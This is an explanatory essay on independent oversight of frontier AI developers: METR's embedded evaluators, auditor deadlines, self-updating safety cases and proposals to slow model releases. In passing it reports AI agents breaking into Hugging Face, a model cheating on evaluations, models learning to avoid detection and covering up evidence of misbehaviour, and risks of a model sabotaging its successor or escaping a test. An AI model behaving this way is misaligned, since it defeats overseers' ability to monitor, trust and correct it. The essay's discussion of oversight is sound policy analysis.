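Embedded evaluators work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. They can watch a model during training, follow the decisions about it and talk directly to staff, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started work as embedded evaluators, and that the company was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief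 executive, Amodei, includes embedded evaluators among five principles for future legislation.

Most of the time saved comes from starting earlier. Suppose an examination takes eleven weeks and staff begin using a model eight weeks before release. An evaluator who starts on the release date finishes eleven weeks later, but one who starts when the staff do finishes three weeks after release. Some of the work may also go faster, because the evaluator can ask an engineer questions in person instead of sending them through the company's lawyers.

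Working inside a company also lets reviewers examine things they otherwise couldn't. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's fairly obvious misbehaviour reassuring in one way, because OpenAI had detected and reported it. If a later model misbehaved less, that could mean training had improved it or had taught it to avoid detection. METR said a normal pre-release evaluation cannot tell which, because that would require deep access to internal systems. In three weeks with that kind of access, one METR employee found several new weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents.

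Working inside a developer limits reviewers' independence. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. METR decides what to publish, but Anthropic can require redactions within agreed categories and decides what belongs in them. METR's earlier tests placed no stricter limits on developers. Anthropic could review and edit the summaries before METR approved them. OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information, although METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. METR warned the public not to treat that evaluation as robust formal oversight.

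Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic, which could withdraw any authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks that under the rules for financial auditors, METR would probably have to recuse itself. METR takes no payment for this work, but it depends on companies for access and accepts free use of their models.

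Later events count partly against Gyges. In November METR published its view that Anthropic had understated its acceleration, which a captured evaluator would be unlikely to do. But the objection about authority still holds because of Anthropic's heavy redactions.

Anthropic compares the arrangement with bank examiners who work inside the banks they oversee. Nuclear plants also have resident inspectors, but the NRC employs them, limits how long they can stay at one plant, and can order the plant to act on what they find. Anthropic concedes that there are no standards yet for evaluators' access or reporting and no settled way to fund evaluators. It aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support them.

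Wider access also creates more places where someone could steal secrets. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to public models and later probed its systems during 2026. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

### Auditors by the end of the year

In September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six of them, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors could be in place a month before those standards are set.

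A company's internal controls, such as its rules on who can stop a test, usually change less often than its models, so one audit can remain useful through several releases. Reviewers can therefore do part of their work on a separate schedule from the examination of each model. Each new model's capabilities still have to be assessed, and deadlines do not make that work faster.

A company that hires its auditor can also replace it, so Anthropic's policy for reviewers of its Risk Reports excludes organisations with a financial stake in Anthropic and advises against any whose success depends entirely on AI companies' goodwill. A large consultancy is less likely than a small specialist to depend on that goodwill, but it may have other interests. Accenture, which is to evaluate Anthropic's models, earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least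 $1 billion in evaluation over five years. That could relieve the shortage of examiners, but it gives Accenture a large stake in keeping the relationship going.

### Safety cases that update themselves

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes software that updates a safety case after every round of design or testing. The developer uses a "builder" to connect each claim to its evidence. A public body or accredited reviewer uses a "validator" to check that the case is complete and the evidence is genuine. A "registry" stores the approved versions so that others can trace what has changed.

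For example, a developer might claim that a filter blocks at least 99 per cent of a set of dangerous requests. If the software ran the test every night and the result fell to 96 per cent, it would mark the claim as unsupported and show which conclusions depended on it. The commentary on Anthropic's August report mentions a gap in one of the company's filters that went unnoticed for eleven months. A nightly test might have found it much sooner, if the test had included the right requests.

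Automatic updates would speed up collecting evidence and finding out-of-date claims, but not the judgement that follows. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the software could have entered either 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on which rule about cheating somebody had chosen beforehand. Both numbers would have looked official, so a reviewer would still have needed to read what the model did.

Lee and colleagues recognise much of the difficulty. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, and some unexpected behaviour emerges only in conditions close to real use. There is often no agreed right answer to test against, so a case may show only that a system is no worse than whatever it replaces. A company that builds a product on someone else's model may not even know when the model has changed. The paper's detailed example is a system for evaluating government tenders, which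 is much easier to assess than a frontier model.

A reviewer's independence depends on who controls the tests. If the developer writes them, sets the pass marks and runs the software, an outside validator may confirm only that the records are in order. An authority could keep some tests secret and run them itself, but it would need more staff and direct access to the model. It would also have to protect the records from the models. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and said developers should protect the tools that record what their models do as carefully as other critical security systems.

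## Should model releases be slowed to fit the time review takes?

METR's study of Anthropic took eleven weeks, but in 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a leading model roughly every ten weeks. Reviewers could work faster, as the NRC is trying to do with reactors, or developers could leave more time between models. In 2026, employees and then executives of the leading AI companies asked for ways to slow down.

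### The employees' letter

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in by OpenAI's agents (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*). Twelve days later, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. By the next day it had 1,224 signatures and the backing of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

The signatories wrote that AI companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that it was hard to predict how much this would speed up progress. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wanted the ability to slow down, but set no date or length for a slowdown.

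The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers create AI above a given level of ability. By that definition, a company that trained a stronger model on schedule but kept it from the public would not be pacing.

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that spending more on safety was no longer enough, and that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Karpf (2026) replied in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that nobody could rely on the AI industry to restrain itself. Amodei had compared METR's monitoring of Anthropic to bank supervision, but Karpf objected that bank supervisors are effective because governments can impose serious penalties. Karpf also pointed out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's public share sale.

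### What the 60-to-90-day wait would restrict

On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay with five principles for a law. Three would give outsiders more to examine: risk assessments whenever a company starts to train a new frontier model or use it internally, compulsory testing by government agencies or licensed organisations, and embedded evaluators. The other two would slow companies down.

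One is a speed limit on *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI models to build better AI models. Companies already do this to some extent, and Amodei wants to stop well short of models that build their successors without human involvement or understanding. He proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days for any frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities". During that time, nobody could use the model to make future frontier models more capable. A government agency could extend the wait substantially.

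Suppose a company finishes training such a model on 1 January 2027 and the wait is 75 days. Until 17 March, its researchers could not have the model write training code for its successor or design experiments to improve it. They could continue that work themselves with help from older models. The company could also use the new model for safety research and sell it to customers during the wait, so the proposal would not pause research or delay release.

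If models finished training as often as Anthropic released them in 2025, the next one would be ready around 8 March, nine days before the wait ended, so the January model would have contributed nothing to its immediate successor. This would weaken the process that METR thought caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration.

Much would depend on how the law defined "significantly". A company might avoid the wait by making many improvements, each too small to count, unless the law compared every model with the last one that had gone through the full wait. It would also be hard to decide which research the wait covers. For example, a program that finds mistakes in training code could make the next model both safer and more capable.

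The wait would also end on a fixed date whatever reviewers had found, much like the Seveso notice for modifications, which needs no consent. Amodei would therefore also let the government block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. That answers part of Karpf's objection, because outside evaluators' findings could then lead to a binding order.

### Delays to training, internal use and release

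Anthropic has delayed several stages of its own work, and some news reports confused them. It postponed *pretraining*, the first stage of building its latest frontier model, from November to January at the earliest. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes the six-week delay as a delay to the model's release, but there was no finished model to release.

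| What Anthropic delayed | For how long | What reviewers can examine in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Security, training plans and existing models, but not the new model |
| Full internal use of a frontier model | While it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring | The model itself, while its use is limited |
| Use of each new leading model to make future models more capable | 14 days after training, as an experiment | The model itself, before it can influence its successor |
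| General release of new frontier models | Until its filters against misuse improve | The filters, and what users could do if they got past them |

Anthropic delayed training its latest model because Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no security incident had prompted the delay. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Anthropic may wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

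A delay at this stage lets reviewers influence how the company makes the model, much as the NRC examines a preliminary design before anyone builds the reactor. This stage is also the best time to improve security, because someone could steal the weights as soon as they exist. But the delay adds no time for testing the finished model, and a company could use up the six weeks before an outside reviewer had anything new to examine.

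Delaying or limiting employees' access to a new model gives reviewers time to look for dangers that arise inside the company, such as one that sabotages its successor or escapes from a test. Anthropic has to let some people use the model to find these problems, so the delay reduces the danger but doesn't remove it.

Delaying the release of a finished model helps most with misuse by customers. Anthropic found that its *misuse classifiers*, the filters that detect dangerous requests, did not yet meet the standard it wanted for more capable models. Reviewers can use the extra time to try to get round these filters. The company's own staff can keep using the model during the delay, so a delay alone does nothing about the dangers inside the company. Delaying release may also keep useful tools from people who defend computer networks. Amodei expects well-built AI to be one of the best defences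 against AI that other people build carelessly or use maliciously.

A long release delay also leaves the public further behind a company's internal models. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, used METR's data to compare Anthropic's internal models with its public ones from late February to late September 2026. The internal models were ahead by about five AECI points on average, a little less than the gain from OpenAI's o1 to o3. Brinton would limit companies to publicly released models for AI research. Under that rule, delaying a release would also delay the research, and outsiders could examine the models that were speeding it up. But the rule would also give a company a strong reason to release a model before its safeguards were ready, and Brinton does not think the rule would be enough on its own.

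### Limits without a fixed date

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on the same day, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing a limit. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

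This approach works better than a 90-day wait when evidence takes a long time to gather. If a laboratory trial took five months, the company would have to stay below the limit for that long. The British offshore rules on material changes work in a similar way. But Altman and Brockman's proposal depends on an agreement between companies, and somebody would have to decide whether the safeguards were good enough. If competitors made that decision, they might be too strict with a rival, or too lenient because they wanted the same treatment later.

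Developers would also need a common measure of ability. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a week earlier that Jakub Pachocki had suggested *perplexity*, which measures how uncertain a model is when it predicts text. A model with a perplexity of four is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely options. Perplexity rises and falls with pretraining loss, so the objections that Anthropic's Kaplan raised to a limit on loss also apply to perplexity. For example, a perplexity limit that stopped GPT-4.5 would have allowed o1 and o3, even though they had higher AECI scores.

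Kaplan offered to work with OpenAI on a better measure. Perplexity could still serve as an early trigger, because a developer can measure it when pretraining ends. Reviewers would then need another test after reinforcement learning.

### What reviewers could finish in time

The table compares the proposed waits with how long reviews have taken or would take. It assumes reviewers start on the day the wait begins.

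| Review | Days | Within 14 days? | Within 60 days? | Within 90 days? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 (ten business days) | About 14 | Just | Yes | Yes |
| METR's review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Outside review under Anthropic's own timetable | 37 | No | Yes | Yes |
| METR's study of agents inside four companies | 64 | No | No | Yes |
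| METR's review of misalignment in the August Risk Report | 67 | No | No | Yes |
| METR's assessment of the acceleration at Anthropic | 77 | No | No | Yes |
| METR's review of automated research in the August Risk Report | 83 | No | No | Yes |
| A five-month laboratory trial with beginners | About 150 | No | No | No |

In 60 days, reviewers could run tests and check a short report. In 90 days, they could also examine the evidence behind a developer's argument, as METR did when it found the faulty survey in Anthropic's February report. Neither wait is long enough for a new laboratory trial or an 18-month review like those for reactors.

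Even a 90-day wait would be tight if the company had to write its own analysis first. Anthropic published its August Risk Report 30 days after the coverage date. If it took as long to write about a new model, and the reviews took as long as METR's two reviews of that report, they would end 97 and 113 days after the wait began. The company could avoid this delay by writing most of the analysis during training and giving reviewers early drafts, or by letting embedded evaluators start before the model was finished.

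A 90-day wait would still leave little time to act on what reviewers found. If they reported on day 83 that a company's monitoring was inadequate, the company would have a week to fix it before its researchers could start using the model to build the next one. An agency could extend the wait, but only if it had the staff to read the report and the confidence to decide within that week.

The wait does not have to change how often a company releases models. But if Anthropic spaced out its releases so that each review finished before the next model came out, an eleven-week review would add about 12 days to the median gap between releases in 2025, and the company would release 4.7 leading models a year instead of 5.6. A five-month trial would add about 85 days and reduce the number to 2.4.

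The smaller slowdown seems a modest burden for the extra time reviewers would gain per model, but it would not reduce their work in proportion to the number of models. If the company's research continued at the same speed, the total amount of change would stay the same, and each new model would differ more from the last. With 2.4 models a year, reviewers would have to examine more than twice as much change in each model. To reduce the total amount of change, companies would have to slow the research as well.

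### Are the waits far too short?

Anthropic has so far adopted only the 14-day wait. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) calls this wholly inadequate. He supposes that Anthropic is six generations away from a model it can no longer control and that no progress happens during the waits, which gives a total delay of 6 × 14 = 84 days. By the same method, a 60-to-90-day wait would add 360 to 540 days, or roughly 12 to 18 months.

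Häggström chose these assumptions to favour Amodei, and the real delay could be much shorter. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses a computer model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project to estimate how long each measure would postpone two milestones. These are the median results:

| Measure | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
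|---|---|---|
| A 60-to-90-day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| A 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The estimates are very uncertain. They also depend on companies keeping up the waits throughout a period of very fast progress. Lifland makes the generous assumption that the longer wait applies to every small improvement. A wait that covered only "significantly" better models would probably achieve less.

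In Lifland's model, the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, although Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the company can use better methods when training starts. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called the same delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Both could be right, because Anthropic might lose its lead over OpenAI even if the delay barely changes when somebody builds a dangerous model.

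Häggström also objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait until competitors do. He argues that a company that thinks it may be about to cause a catastrophe should take any chance to delay it, whatever its rivals do. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it argued that a company acting alone could lose its influence over less careful competitors. A 14-day trial could still show whether a company can separate safety research from capability research in practice, and Lifland values it partly for that.

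Lifland disagrees more fundamentally with Amodei's fifth principle, on how a government should slow the whole industry. Johnson reports that Amodei considered either limiting the computing power that companies spend on AI research or blocking stronger models until their safeguards improve to match. Amodei prefers the second method because it rewards companies for making safer technology, while Lifland prefers the first.

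Blocking models until their safeguards improve would require reviewers to decide whether a model's safeguards matched its abilities, which is the slowest part of the present system. Lifland expects such decisions to be contested because the science of assessing risk is immature. METR could not even settle on a time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol. To enforce a limit on computing power, an official would only have to check how much a company used. But the limit would not reward a company for improving its safeguards, and more efficient methods would let it do more research with the same computing power. A government could use the limit to slow research while reviewers learned how to judge safeguards, though it would have to keep tightening the limit as methods improved.

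### Rivals at home and abroad

VandeHei and Allen report that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape regulation to suit themselves. Risk assessments and evaluators cost money, and a company of Anthropic's size can afford them more easily than a start-up can. Anthropic also has embedded evaluators already, so a law requiring them would create less new work for it than for some rivals.

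Other parts of the plan fit that explanation less well. The waiting period would mainly restrict the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Amodei also opposes broad limits on state AI laws and any weakening of companies' liability for the harm they cause. A company that wanted a law to protect it would probably ask for both.

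The delays may be less of a financial sacrifice for Anthropic than they appear. Nolan reports that its shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement, less than two weeks after they began trading. One morning's prices are weak evidence, but investors apparently did not expect the delay to do the company serious harm. Their reaction also suggests that other companies could afford a delay.

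Foreign competitors are a harder problem, because a US law would not bind a developer in China. Amodei opposes a general pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He thinks the United States can take reasonable precautions if it also restricts China's access to advanced chips, and he wants the two governments to cooperate on safety. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

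Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would use up about two months of the American lead by the time AI could automate AI research, and perhaps five months by the time it could do most office work. That might be acceptable if reviewers needed only a few months with each model, but Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. The AI Futures Project therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China refused, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without falling behind.
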